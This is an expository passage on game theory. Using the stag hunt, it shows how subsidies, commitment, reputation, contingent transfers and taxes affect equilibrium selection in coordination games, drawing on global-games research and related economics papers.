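Suppose a hare is worth an unknown amount *x* to both hunters, while a shared stag still pays 4 each and hunting stag alone pays 0. Each hunter looks around the forest and estimates *x* with a small error. The two errors are independent, average zero and have the same distribution. Before looking, the hunters think all values of *x* in a wide range are equally likely, and the range extends below 0 and above 4. Van Damme and Carlsson solve this game for any number of hunters. With two hunters, the argument has four steps:

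1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 expects more from a hare than from a shared stag, and so hunts hare whatever the other does. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag whatever the other does.
2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 4 thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. If it is higher, the other hunts hare. Stag therefore has an expected payoff of at most 2, compared with 4 for Hare. The difference is large enough that a hunter with an estimate slightly below 4 also hunts hare.
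3. This creates a new, lower boundary above which both hunters hunt hare. A hunter at the new boundary again expects at most 2 from Stag, so the boundary falls further. This continues as long as it is above 2.
4. The same reasoning works upwards from 0. A hunter at the lower boundary thinks the other is at least 1/2 likely to hunt stag, so Stag has an expected payoff of at least 2. This boundary rises as long as it is below 2.

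The boundaries meet at 2, so each hunter hunts stag if their estimate is below 2 and hare if it is above 2. This result requires only that the hunters repeatedly rule out strictly dominated strategies, not that they play an equilibrium.

The cut-off is 2 whatever the size of the errors. If *x* is 3 and the errors are tiny, both estimates are close to 3, so both hunters choose Hare, the risk-dominant action. The two approaches agree because a hunter at the cut-off thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. Harsanyi and Selten had to assume something like this belief, but here it follows from how the hunters get their information.

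Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, explain why the result also holds when the players differ. A hunter at their own cut-off is indifferent, so their belief that the other will hunt stag must equal the confidence they need, *c*ᵢ. The first hunter's belief is the probability that the gap between the two estimates falls on one side of a certain value, and the second's is the probability that it falls on the other side. The two beliefs therefore add up to 1. With tiny errors, the hunters switch at almost the same value of *x*, where

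*c*₁ + *c*₂ = 1.

Risk dominance also switches from one equilibrium to the other at this cut-off. For example, if the second hunter gets 2 from hunting stag alone, the condition is *x*/4 + (*x* − 2)/2 = 1, so the cut-off is 8/3.

The argument requires many rounds of reasoning. Suppose the errors are equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The first round lowers the upper boundary from 4 to about 3.85 and the second to about 3.73, and a hunter whose estimate is 3 needs eleven rounds to rule out Stag. With errors a tenth as large, the same hunter needs more than a hundred, because one round can't lower the boundary by more than the largest possible gap between the estimates. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau considered his hunters much less rational, since he believed they didn't think even about the next day.

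### How a subsidy moves the cut-off

If the planner pays each hunter *s* for choosing Stag, a hunter at the cut-off expects 2 + *s* from Stag, so the cut-off moves to

*x* = 2 + *s*.

When a hare is worth 3, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 per hunter is enough. If the subsidies differ, the required confidence is (*x* − *s*ᵢ)/4, and the cut-off is 2 + (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2. The planner therefore has to pay a total of just over 2, as with risk dominance, but doesn't have to assume that the hunters follow that rule. Without that assumption, a planner who can't charge fees would have to pay 1 more if the hunters were certain of the payoffs.

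A hunter who receives a subsidy of 1 and knows that a hare is worth 3 would still prefer Hare if the other hunted hare. The subsidy works because it makes Stag dominant when a hunter estimates the hare's value at below 1, which makes Stag safer at slightly higher estimates, and so on up to 3.

However, the planner pays the subsidy whenever the hunters choose Stag, even if they would have chosen it anyway. Suppose *x* is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 6. The hunters choose Stag when *x* is below 2 without a subsidy, and when it is below 3 with a subsidy of 1 each. Four-fifths of the planner's spending therefore goes to hunts that needed no subsidy.

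A planner who can verify both hunters' actions can avoid most of this cost by promising to pay *t* to a hunter who chooses Stag when the other does not. This promise raises the expected payoff from Stag at the cut-off to 2 + *t*/2, so a promise of 2 has the same effect as a subsidy of 1 to each hunter. When the errors are tiny, the hunters choose different actions only if *x* is very close to the cut-off, so the planner rarely has to pay.

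### Choosing a subsidy before the state is known

Heijmans (2024), in *Equity and Efficiency*, works out the subsidies a planner needs to reach a chosen threshold. In the two-player case, acting costs player *i* *c*ᵢ (here a cost, not a required confidence) and brings a benefit *b*ᵢ if the other player also acts. Acting also brings an uncertain payoff *θ*, the state, which can be negative and which the players observe with small private errors. The planner must announce the subsidies before *θ* is drawn and can't make them depend on it. The planner wants both players to act when *θ* is above the threshold *τ* and neither to act when it is below.

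A player whose estimate is exactly *τ* must be indifferent between acting and not acting. If both players switch at *τ*, this player thinks the other is 1/2 likely to act, so

*τ* − *c*ᵢ + ½*b*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ = 0, or *s*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ − ½*b*ᵢ − *τ*.

When *τ* is 0, the subsidy is the cost minus half the benefit. In the Stag–Hare game, the cost of hunting stag is the hare a hunter gives up, worth 3, and the benefit is the 4 the hunter gets if the other hunts stag too, so the subsidy is 3 − 4/2 = 1.

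The subsidies are unique because a player with any other subsidy would not be indifferent at *τ*. Identical players get the same amount because they have the same costs, benefits and beliefs at the threshold. The subsidy doesn't make acting dominant at *τ*, because a player who knew that the other would stay out would lose half of *b*ᵢ by acting. If joint action is worth its cost (*b*ᵢ > *c*ᵢ), the subsidy at *τ* = 0 covers less than half the cost.

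Heijmans's uniqueness result is that each exact pair of cut-offs requires its own pair of subsidies. But a planner who doesn't mind a small difference between the hunters' cut-offs has many schemes to choose from. Subsidies of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, also move the cut-offs to about 3 when the errors are tiny. The hunter with the larger subsidy switches at a slightly higher estimate, but the difference disappears as the errors shrink.

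In one of these schemes, divide and conquer, the planner gets the first player to start acting at a slightly lower state than the second. If the errors are small enough, the first player at their cut-off knows that the other won't act, so they need the full payment of *c*₁ − *τ*₁. The second player at their cut-off knows that the first will act, so they need only *c*₂ − *b*₂ − *τ*₂. With both thresholds close to 0, the hunters get approximately 3 and −1, which are the divide-and-conquer payments. The total cost is the same as paying each hunter 1.

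Treating the players equally therefore costs nothing extra here. Heijmans proves that the cost of an equal scheme approaches that of the cheapest unequal one as the uncertainty disappears. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, states that this result is for identical players. For example, when the second hunter gets 2 from hunting stag alone, the formula gives subsidies of 1 and 0, while divide and conquer has a net cost of zero. Even for identical players, schemes that cost the same in theory may not work equally well in practice. In the experiments reported in *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure* (Heijmans and Suetens, 2025), subsidies based on risk dominance increased coordination more effectively, or at a lower cost, than divide and conquer.

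The approach also changes the best bonuses for a team. In the earlier example, a worker's effort costs 200 and raises the chance of success by 2/3 if the other works and by 2/9 if the other shirks. A worker who thinks the other is equally likely to work or shirk expects effort to raise the chance by 4/9. Each worker's bonus is therefore 200 ÷ 4/9 = 450, instead of 300 for one and 900 for the other. Bonuses offered secretly approach the same figure.

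A planner who commits to a subsidy before the state is known can harm the players by paying too much, because the subsidy can lead them to coordinate on the wrong action. The two shares of a stag are worth more than two hares only if *x* is below 4, so the best cut-off for the hunters is 4, which requires a subsidy of 2 each. The payments of 3 each that make Stag dominant when a hare is worth 3 would raise the cut-off to 5. If a hare then turned out to be worth 4.5, they would pursue a stag worth 8 in total and give up hares worth 9.

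### Whom to subsidise

In Sákovics and Steiner's two-player example, the planner instead pays only the player with the smaller benefit from joint investment. Investing costs *c*ᵢ and pays *b*ᵢ only if both invest, so a player who receives a subsidy *s*ᵢ for investing must believe the other will invest with probability at least (*c*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)/*b*ᵢ. The planner wants to spend as little as possible while making the two players' required probabilities add up to 1. Each unit of subsidy lowers the recipient's required probability by 1/*b*ᵢ, which is larger when *b*ᵢ is smaller.

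For example, suppose both players have a cost of 3, but the first has a benefit of 4 and the second a benefit of 5.

| Scheme | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidise only the first | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Subsidise only the second | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Heijmans's formula | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In Sákovics and Steiner's main model, a project succeeds if enough of its many players invest. Each player observes the critical mass with a small private error. The planner first subsidises those who contribute most to the critical mass relative to their own benefit from success. Because the effect of each unit of money doesn't diminish, the cheapest policy covers the whole cost for some players and pays others nothing. Anchor stores, which pay low rents in shopping malls, fit this rule. Sákovics and Steiner note that anchor stores' sales per square foot are similar in ordinary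 and very large malls, which suggests that these stores depend little on the other shops.

Heijmans points out that the two models have different kinds of uncertainty. In Sákovics and Steiner's model, joint investment is always efficient, and the players are unsure only how much investment the project needs. This explains why oversubsidising can't lead their players to the wrong outcome. The difference in the table comes from the planners' goals rather than the kind of uncertainty, because all three schemes move the cut-off to the same place in Heijmans's two-player game when the errors are tiny. Sákovics and Steiner's planner wants the cheapest way to reach a given chance of coordination, while Heijmans's wants both players to switch at exactly the same point. That requirement costs an extra 0.1 in this example, which most planners would have little reason to pay unless they also cared about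 spreading the money more evenly.

The planner can also offer a programme that players choose whether to join based on their beliefs. Shen and Zou (2018), in *Intervention with Screening in Global Games*, design one that attracts only a small group of "pivotal agents", whose private signals are neither very good nor very bad. Their participation makes others more confident, which makes still others more confident. Shen and Zou find that this programme costs less than conventional government guarantees and creates less moral hazard, the incentive to be careless when protected.

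### When private information doesn't select an equilibrium

The cut-off argument starts from cases in which one action is dominant. If both hunters know that a hare is worth between 1 and 3, and each knows that the other knows it, neither action is ever dominant, so the argument can't start. Van Damme and Carlsson report that in two-by-two games the result doesn't depend on the exact distributions or on which payoffs are uncertain, provided the players consider a wide enough range of games possible. That range must include games in which an action is dominant, but the players can think those games very unlikely.

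The players' uncertainty must also be about something they share. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a version closer to Rousseau's story, in which each hunter may independently come across an unusually tempting hare. Suppose an ordinary hare is worth 3, but each hunter has a probability *e* of meeting one worth more than 4. If a hunter meets an ordinary hare and expects the other to hunt stag unless tempted, Stag gives him 4(1 − *e*) on average, so it is still a best response if *e* is at most 1/4. But if each expects the other always to hunt hare, both hunt hare, so both equilibria survive however small *e* is.

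The difference is that a hunter who sees a tempting hare learns nothing about what the other has seen. In the original global game, a hunter with a high estimate has reason to think the other's estimate is high too, and to worry about what the other thinks in turn. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right version depends on the situation. A planner should therefore ask why the players are uncertain. The global game is a good model of two firms that separately estimate demand for the same technology, but not of two firms that may each have a private emergency.

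Uncertainty about the payoffs no longer selects an equilibrium once the payoffs become public. If an official credibly announces that a hare is worth 3, the hunters' private estimates no longer matter, and both Stag–Stag and Hare–Hare are equilibria again. Selection in a global game depends on the payoffs not being common knowledge, even though the errors can be so small that each hunter knows the payoffs almost exactly.

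Recent work has found further limits in games with more than two actions. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) describes a theorem by Veiel (2025) for a class of two-player games in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the other. Veiel proves that small private errors select a unique equilibrium exactly when no set of actions closed under best replies contains a risk-dominant better-response cycle. A better-response cycle is a series of switches, each profitable for the player who makes it, that ends where it began.

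The Stag–Hare game has no such cycles, because each profitable switch raises the game's potential. A planner choosing among several technologies or levels of investment can't assume this. The 2026 paper shows that cycles can't arise if the payoffs have a low-rank structure, meaning they depend on only a few common factors. This is encouraging for simple applications, but the planner has to know something about the structure of the whole game instead of just comparing two equilibria.

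### What players learn from an offer

Subsidies of 1 each work only if both hunters know about both payments. Suppose each hunter believes that they alone have received an offer, and that the other knows this. Each then expects a cut-off of 2 + 1/2 = 2.5, so both hunt hare when a hare is worth 3. To overcome this, the planner would have to offer each hunter just over 2 instead of just over 1. Halac and colleagues' secret offers avoid this problem because both workers know how the scheme works.

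Publicity creates a different problem if the planner knows more about the payoffs than the players do. Suppose the planner can see *x* exactly and publicly offers each hunter 1 only when *x* is between 2 and 3, because below 2 the hunters would choose Stag anyway and above 3 the offer would be too small. The hunters can then infer from an offer that *x* is between 2 and 3. With the subsidy, hunting stag pays 5 with a partner and 1 alone, so neither action is dominant in this range. Each hunter knows this, and knows that the other does, so the process of elimination can't start. After the offer, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag and also for both to hunt hare.

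George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan showed in *Signaling in a Global Game* (2006) that a policy chosen after the planner learns the state can bring back multiple equilibria, because players learn from the choice. Heijmans avoids this by having the planner commit to the same subsidies in every state, so players learn nothing about *θ* from an offer. The drawback in the Stag–Hare game is that the planner also pays the hunters when they would have hunted stag without a subsidy.

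A planner with information can sometimes use it instead of money. In *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection*, Ebert, Kadane and colleagues give an example in which there are three possible states and a player who takes the risky action alone gets nothing.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Payoff to each if both take the risky action | 9 | 4 | 3 |
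| Payoff from the safe action | 5.5 | 0 | 2 |

The players take the risky action only if its shared payoff is, on average, at least twice the safe payoff. If they learn nothing, the risky action's shared payoff averages 6.2, which is less than twice the safe average of 3.35, so they play safe. If they learn the state, they take the risky action only in state 2, which has a probability of 0.2.

The planner does better by revealing less. It publicly recommends the risky action in states 2 and 3, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to recommend it in state 1. Averaged over the cases in which the planner recommends the risky action, the shared payoff is exactly twice the safe payoff, so the players follow the recommendation. They coordinate on the risky action with probability 0.75, and their expected payoff rises from 4.15 under full disclosure to 5.325.

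This method assumes that the players follow risk dominance and choose the risky action in a tie. Inostroza and Pavan's *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (2025) assumes instead that players choose whichever equilibrium the planner likes least. A planner facing such players can't rely on a recommendation that only just satisfies risk dominance, because the safe equilibrium still exists after the players hear it.

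## When the planner's chosen payment is itself an equilibrium

So far the planner has had a fixed goal, and the only question has been its cost. But a planner usually expects to gain from spending money, and chooses an offer by predicting how the players will respond. This makes the planner a third decision-maker. Suppose the planner in the Stag–Hare game gains *B* if both hunters hunt stag and nothing otherwise, and wants to keep as much of *B* as possible.

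The planner moves first and commits to subsidies *s*₁ and *s*₂, each zero or more, for choosing Stag. Both hunters see the offer and then choose simultaneously. A hunter's strategy is a plan that names an action for every offer the planner could make, including offers it never makes. The three strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- After every possible offer, the hunters' actions form a Nash equilibrium of the game which that offer creates.
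- Given the hunters' plans, no other offer would leave the planner better off.

The first condition rules out empty threats. The hunters can't plan to hunt hare after an offer of 5 each, because each would then do better with Stag whatever the other did. But many offers leave two equilibria, and the condition allows the hunters to plan on either.

### The range of equilibrium payments

Hare–Hare remains an equilibrium as long as neither subsidy is above 3. Stag–Stag is an equilibrium after every offer. Suppose the hunters plan to hunt stag if the subsidies total at least *T* and hare otherwise, where *T* is any amount that is at most 3 and at most *B*. These plans meet the first condition, because subsidies that total less than 3 leave Hare–Hare as an equilibrium. The planner gets *B* − *T* by offering *T*, less by offering more, and 0 by offering less. Offering *T* is therefore a best choice,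 and *T* is an equilibrium payment.

No equilibrium payment can be higher. A planner paying more than *B* would do better to offer nothing, and one paying more than 3 could get the same result for less by offering one hunter slightly over 3 and the other nothing. If the hunters don't randomise, the possible payments range from 0 to the smaller of *B* and 3.

With *B* = 5, for example, the planner might pay nothing and keep 5, or pay 3 and keep 2. Hunters who would turn down a small offer end up richer than hunters who would accept it. This resembles bargaining, but the hunters needn't be trying to extract anything. They will turn down a small offer if each expects the other to hunt hare after it, since hare is then the best response.

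The planner may also offer nothing in equilibrium. If *B* is 3 or less and the hunters hunt hare whenever Hare–Hare is an equilibrium, the planner offers nothing because getting them to hunt stag would require paying more than the stag hunt is worth to it. If *B* is above 3, the planner can pay enough to guarantee Stag–Stag and still profit, so every equilibrium ends in Stag–Stag and only the size of the payment is undetermined.

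A selection rule removes this freedom by fixing how the hunters respond to each offer.

| How the hunters respond | Total the planner pays for Stag–Stag | Smallest *B* at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| They follow payoff dominance | 0 | No minimum |
| They follow risk dominance | 2 | 2 |
| They hunt hare whenever Hare–Hare is an equilibrium | 3 | 3 |
| No rule fixes their response | Anything from 0 to the smaller of *B* and 3 | Depends on their plans |

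If the planner can also charge fees for hunting stag, the range runs from −2 to the smaller of *B* and 2. The upper limit falls because the planner can guarantee Stag–Stag at a net cost of just over 2. The price under risk dominance is then also the most the planner could pay in any equilibrium.

The equilibrium payment has an upper limit because the planner dislikes paying. Chan also allows for a benevolent planner who cares only about the agents' payoffs before any payments. Such a planner wouldn't mind paying 10 to hunters who expected it, so there would be no limit.

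Angeletos and colleagues find a similar problem in currency crises. In their model, a central bank can raise interest rates, at a cost, to discourage speculators from attacking its currency. The bank knows how strong its position is, but each speculator has only a noisy private estimate of this. In one equilibrium, speculators ignore the interest rate, so the bank never raises it. In each of many others, speculators become less aggressive only when the rate reaches a particular level, and banks of intermediate strength raise it to exactly that level. Very weak banks find the defence too expensive, and very strong ones don't need it. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap because the speculators' expectations determine the bank's best policy.

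The speculators' trap arises because the bank's choice reveals information, whereas the hunters have two equilibria even though everyone knows all the payoffs.

### What happens at a tie

When the subsidies add up to exactly 2, neither equilibrium risk dominates the other. Suppose the hunters hunt hare in a tie and *B* is 5. Any offer above 2 works, but the planner could always offer slightly less and still succeed, while an offer of exactly 2 fails. The planner therefore has no best offer, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. One exists only if the hunters hunt stag in a tie, although their payoffs give them no reason to.

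Halac handles the problem by asking whether the target would be the only equilibrium if the planner raised each payment by any positive amount, however small. Subsidies of 3 and 0 pass this test, so the cost of certainty counts as 3 even though Hare–Hare is still an equilibrium when the larger subsidy is exactly 3.

Chan needs a more general solution, because the same gap appears under many selection rules. In the simplest case, one agent values an action at 1 and has to pay the principal for permission to take it. The agent accepts every price below 1 and rejects every price above it. If the agent also rejects a price of exactly 1, there is no highest price the agent will accept. Chan therefore treats a scheme as successful if other schemes arbitrarily close to it succeed, which makes 1 the optimal price here and 2 the optimal total for hunters who follow risk dominance.

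Neither device predicts how real people behave when they are indifferent. If money comes in units of 0.01, the planner can pay 2.01, and an equilibrium exists however the hunters break ties. In practice the planner should leave a larger margin, since its estimate of the hunters' payoffs could easily be wrong by more than a cent.

### Taking away commitment

A planner who can make outcome-contingent promises pays 0 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, for any positive *B* and any selection rule. By promising 4 to a lone stag hunter, the planner can get both players to hunt stag without paying anything. It can therefore secure the whole of *B*, and it would reject any offer that left it with less. Ties don't matter, because a promise of 4 costs the planner no more than a promise of 3.01.

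However, this depends on the planner being unable to change its mind. If it decides what to pay after the hunt, a payment can no longer affect what the hunters did, so the planner pays nothing, even to a hunter who trusted the promise and went home empty-handed. Hunters who foresee this ignore the promise. The subsidies fail for the same reason, and the hunters are back in the original game with its two equilibria.

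The planner might also choose its payment rule at the same time as the hunters choose their actions, so they can't see the rule first. In a Nash equilibrium of this three-way game, the rule must pay nothing at the outcome the hunters reach, because otherwise the planner could save money by changing it. In one equilibrium, both hunt stag and the planner promises 4 to a lone stag hunter. In another, both hunt hare and the planner promises nothing. In the second case, the planner wouldn't gain by adding the promise, because the hunters choose without seeing it, and neither hunter would gain by switching to Stag. The promise eliminates Hare–Hare only if the hunters know about it before they choose and believe it.

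### Promises the planner can afford to keep

A planner that would never willingly break a promise may still lack the money to keep it. Bassetto (2005), in *Equilibrium and government commitment*, argues that economists often overlook this when they study governments. In the usual approach, which Bassetto calls the Ramsey timing, the government fixes an action, such as a tax rate and a level of spending, before households choose. But if every household then saved nothing, a government that taxes only the income from savings would have no revenue and couldn't spend what it had announced. Bassetto's alternative, the Schelling timing, lets the government commit to a response to everything households might do, provided that it could carry out each one.

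In one of Bassetto's examples, each household is more productive when the others work harder, and the government wants to encourage work with a subsidy. It must collect taxes before paying the subsidy, and the tax office has a fixed cost. With Bassetto's parameter values, output per household is about 10.8 if households expect the subsidy and 0.005 if they don't, while the tax office costs 0.5. Under the Ramsey timing, announcing the tax and the subsidy is enough to reach the good outcome. But households that expect no subsidy produce too little to pay even for the tax office, so the government can't subsidise them and their expectation is correct. No strategy the government could carry out removes this equilibrium.

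In the Stag–Hare game, eliminating Hare–Hare with a promise requires the planner to have slightly more than 3 available in case one hunter hunts stag alone. Guaranteeing Stag–Stag with subsidies alone requires the same sum, but the planner spends it instead of keeping it. If the hunters know that the planner has only 2, a promise of 4 can't reassure them more than a promise of 2, and Hare–Hare remains an equilibrium.

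Bassetto also describes a case where outside insurance solves the problem. A government owes money abroad and repays it by taxing output. If output is low, it has to raise the tax rate or default, and either can discourage work. In the numerical example, a government with a debt of 0.5 can respond to low output in ways that leave only the good equilibrium. With a debt of 1, full repayment is still the best outcome, but every strategy also allows a bad equilibrium.

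Suppose the government can now buy a security that pays exactly the tax revenue it loses when output falls short. It can then keep the tax rate fixed and repay its debt whatever happens, so households have no reason to fear a higher rate or a default. They all work the efficient amount, output doesn't fall short, and the security pays nothing. Bassetto suggests that an international lender could provide this insurance for free, though the lender might have to monitor the government, which would have less reason to be careful once insured.

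Bassetto argues that when a feasible strategy can remove the bad equilibrium, the government needs institutions that stop it from abandoning that strategy later, but that when no such strategy exists, commitment doesn't help and the government needs new instruments, such as the insurance. A planner whose promise to the hunters has failed should likewise find out whether they doubted its honesty or its ability to pay.

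### How much commitment is enough

Most planners fall somewhere between keeping every promise and keeping none. *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games* (Barthélemy and Mengus, 2024) models this with a cost *κ* that a government bears whenever it departs from its announced policy, which might be embarrassment or the political damage from breaking a law or a treaty. The government keeps its word only when it loses no more than *κ* by doing so.

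In the Stag–Hare game, hunters can believe a promise of *t* to a lone stag hunter if *t* is at most *κ*. If the hunters follow payoff dominance, the planner needs no commitment. If they follow risk dominance, it must promise each slightly more than 2, so *κ* must be above 2. Eliminating Hare–Hare requires *κ* to be above 3. The planner pays nothing in any of these cases if both hunt stag, but it needs a stronger reason to keep its promise when its aim is more demanding.

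Barthélemy and Mengus find that a government often needs far less commitment when people choose from a continuous range of actions. Their main example is a central bank that cuts interest rates to rescue banks in a crisis. If bankers expect a rescue, they hold too little cash, and the central bank then wants to rescue them. There are many such equilibria, each with a different expected interest rate.

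The central bank can eliminate them by committing to a rate slightly above whatever rate the bankers expect. Each banker would then want to hold slightly more cash than the others, so no expectation of a rescue can be self-fulfilling. The promised rate can be so close to the one the central bank would prefer after the crisis that even a tiny *κ* is enough to make it keep its word. The central bank therefore doesn't need to promise never to rescue anyone, which would be much harder to believe.

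The hunters can't respond to a small change in this way, because they have no action slightly closer to Stag than Hare is. The planner has to offer enough to make one of them switch completely. Barthélemy and Mengus show that the required commitment is generally positive when actions are discrete, and that their upper limit on it shrinks as the gaps between actions get smaller.

The continuous result is also fragile, because it requires the central bank to know what bankers expect and the bankers to respond to tiny differences in the interest rate. Barthélemy and Mengus warn that it may fail if information is imperfect, if intervention has a fixed cost or if the game is repeated. The result is a good argument against assuming that only absolute commitment can work, but a planner shouldn't rely on commitment being almost free.

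### When discretion creates the problem

A planner without commitment can create a bad equilibrium even when the players had no coordination problem to begin with. King (2006), in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, shows this with an example that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott sketched in 1977. People decide whether to live on a floodplain, and a government that wants to maximise their welfare decides whether to build a dam, paid for by an equal tax on everyone. The numbers below fit King's assumptions.

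| Payoff to each person | No dam | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives elsewhere** | 10 | 8 |
| **Lives on the floodplain** | 5 | 9 |

The best outcome is for everyone to live elsewhere without a dam, because the dam costs each person 2 and living on the plain without floods is worth only 1 more than living elsewhere. But once everyone lives on the plain, building the dam is better than letting the plain flood.

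King compares several orders of play:

- If the government and a single resident choose simultaneously, there are two equilibria. In one, the resident lives elsewhere and the government doesn't build. In the other, the resident lives on the plain and the government builds.
- If the government commits first, it refuses to build. Each person then compares 10 with 5 and lives elsewhere, whatever anyone else does.
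- If a single resident chooses first, the government's lack of commitment does no harm. The resident knows that moving to the plain would lead to a dam and a payoff of 9, and so stays away and gets 10.
- If many residents choose before the government does, both equilibria return. Nobody can affect the government's decision alone. Someone who expects the others to live on the plain also expects a dam, and so prefers 9 on the plain to 8 elsewhere.

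Under discretion, unlike under commitment, people on the floodplain need to predict what their neighbours will do, because their neighbours' choices determine whether there will be a dam. The government's readiness to help therefore turns separate decisions into a coordination game in which everyone can end up with 9 instead of 10.

King's appendix shows that the government can solve the problem through how it pays for the dam. Suppose only floodplain residents pay the tax. Even if everyone lives there and shares the cost, each gets 9, but someone who moves away pays nothing and gets 10. So nobody lives on the plain, even though the government would still build a dam if everyone did.

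This works like the earlier taxes on a player's own action, but it also requires some commitment. A benevolent government that could choose the tax shares after people had decided where to live would want to make everyone equally well off. If everyone lived on the plain, a person who left would then gain nothing, so the bad equilibrium would survive. The government therefore has to promise not to share out the cost later, but it doesn't have to promise never to build. The first promise may be easier to keep, because the government can put the tax rule in law and still protect people from floods.

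### Reputation

Monderer and Tennenholtz's planner depends on a reputation for keeping its promises. To see when that reputation is worth protecting, suppose the planner meets a new pair of hunters each season, and each pair plays the risk-dominant equilibrium. If the planner ever breaks a promise, all later pairs ignore its offers and hunt hare. The planner values money next season *δ* times as much as money now, where *δ* is between 0 and 1.

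After a pair has earned subsidies totalling 2, the planner can save 2 by refusing to pay, but it then loses *B* − 2 in every later season. It keeps its promise if

*δ*(*B* − 2)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, which simplifies to *δB* ≥ 2.

With *B* = 3, *δ* must be at least 2/3. A less patient planner would break its promise even though the arrangement is profitable every season.

A promise of 2 to a lone stag hunter also brings the hunters to the tipping point under risk dominance, and the planner has a stronger incentive to keep it because the promise usually costs nothing, which leaves the planner more to lose. If one hunter chooses Hare by mistake and such mistakes are rare, the planner weighs paying 2 now against keeping almost all of *B* in every later season. It keeps the promise if *δB*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, which for *B* = 3 means *δ* must be at least 2/5.

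The drawback is that a planner who rarely has to pay has few chances to show that it keeps its promises. A planner who pays a subsidy every season builds a visible record, but one who insures lone hunters may go years without paying anyone, so the hunters can't tell whether it would pay.

Reputation can also bring back the problem of multiple equilibria. Whatever the value of *δ*, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which no pair of hunters ever believes the planner. The planner then has no reputation to protect and no reason to pay, so the hunters are right not to believe it. Barthélemy and Mengus make a similar point about governments: repeated play can restore multiple equilibria unless a government has a large ability to commit from some other source. A planner without an established record might do better to deposit the money with someone the hunters already trust.

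### Schemes that have to balance their budget

If no outsider will pay, the hunters could agree to compensate each other. Dubey and Sahi (2024) study such contracts, with transfers that depend on the outcome, in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*. A court has to enforce the contract, since nobody would willingly pay once the game had ended.

An equal contract can't eliminate Hare–Hare if the hunters can pay only from what they catch. When one hunts stag and the other hare, they have a single hare worth 3. Even if the stag hunter gets all of it, that is only as much as hunting hare would have yielded. An unequal contract can eliminate Hare–Hare, for example if the first hunter gives the second 1 when both hunt hare, and the second gives the first 2.5 when the first hunts stag alone.

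| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 4 |

Stag is now dominant for the first hunter, so the second hunter's best response is also Stag. This makes Stag–Stag the only equilibrium. Neither hunter pays anything there, and the scheme's budget would balance at every other outcome too. The scheme uses the same idea as divide and conquer, but the hunters provide the money themselves.

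Contracts like this can also support terrible outcomes. Suppose the first hunter has to give the second 4 if both hunt hare, and the second has to give the first 2 if both hunt stag.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 6, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | −1, 7 |

Stag is again dominant for the first hunter, but the second now prefers Hare. The first therefore hunts stag alone and gets nothing, the second gets 3, and again neither pays the other. Dubey and Sahi show that with large enough transfers, players can make any pair of actions an equilibrium by punishing whoever deviates.

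They regard this as too permissive and propose two main restrictions. Budget balance requires that the equilibrium needs no outside money on average. Transparency rules out transfers at outcomes that never occur in the equilibrium, on the grounds that a transfer must be "seen to be believed". They also require that no player does worse than in the starting equilibrium.

Transparency would rule out both of these contracts, along with the planner's promise to a lone stag hunter. A contract for Stag–Stag could then transfer money only when both hunted stag. That would not reassure a hunter who expects the other to hunt hare, so Hare–Hare would remain an equilibrium. Dubey and Sahi accept this because they don't try to predict which equilibrium players will reach. Transparency seems too strict as a general requirement. People believe in fire insurance before their own house burns down because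 they have seen insurers pay others. But transparency is a reasonable warning about a promise that nobody has seen anyone keep.

### Planners who profit from the tax

A planner who keeps the tax revenue may prefer that the hunters keep hunting hare. Suppose the planner can tax hare hunting and the hunters play the risk-dominant equilibrium. If the taxes on the two hunters total slightly less than 2, both keep hunting hare and the planner collects almost 2. If the taxes total slightly more than 2, both hunt stag and the planner collects nothing but gains *B*. The planner therefore moves them to Stag–Stag only if *B* is greater than 2.

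The conflict is worse if the hunters hunt hare whenever Hare–Hare is an equilibrium. The planner can then take the full 3 from each hunter, because one who switched to Stag alone would still get nothing. It collects 6 and leaves each hunter with 0, so it prefers Stag–Stag only if *B* is greater than 6. The hunters' pessimism about each other, which makes subsidies more expensive, can therefore increase what a planner collects in taxes.

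A planner can also earn money by charging for Stag, but this makes the better equilibrium less likely. Ennis and Keister (2003), in *Aggregate Demand Management with Multiple Equilibria*, study a government that taxes trade to pay for a public good. It has to set the tax before it knows whether everyone or no one will produce goods and look for trading partners. If nobody produces, the tax raises nothing whatever its rate, so the rate that is ideal when everyone produces would be best if the tax did not affect whether people produce.

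Ennis and Keister show that this rate is too high if the chance of reaching the better equilibrium depends on risk dominance. Cutting the rate slightly does almost no harm if everyone produces, because the rate was already the best for that case. But the cut makes production more attractive and noticeably raises the chance that everyone will produce.

The same trade-off appears in the Stag–Hare game with an uncertain hare. As before, suppose that *x*, the value of a hare, is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 6 and that each hunter estimates it with a tiny private error. A fee of *f* for hunting stag lowers the cut-off from 2 to 2 − *f*, so both hunt stag with probability (4 − *f*)/8. The planner's expected revenue is

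2*f*(4 − *f*)/8,

which is highest at *f* = 2, where it equals 1. A planner who assumed that the hunters would always reach the better equilibrium would expect them to hunt stag whenever *x* was below 4 − *f*. It would charge 3 and expect to collect 2.25, but would actually collect only 0.75.

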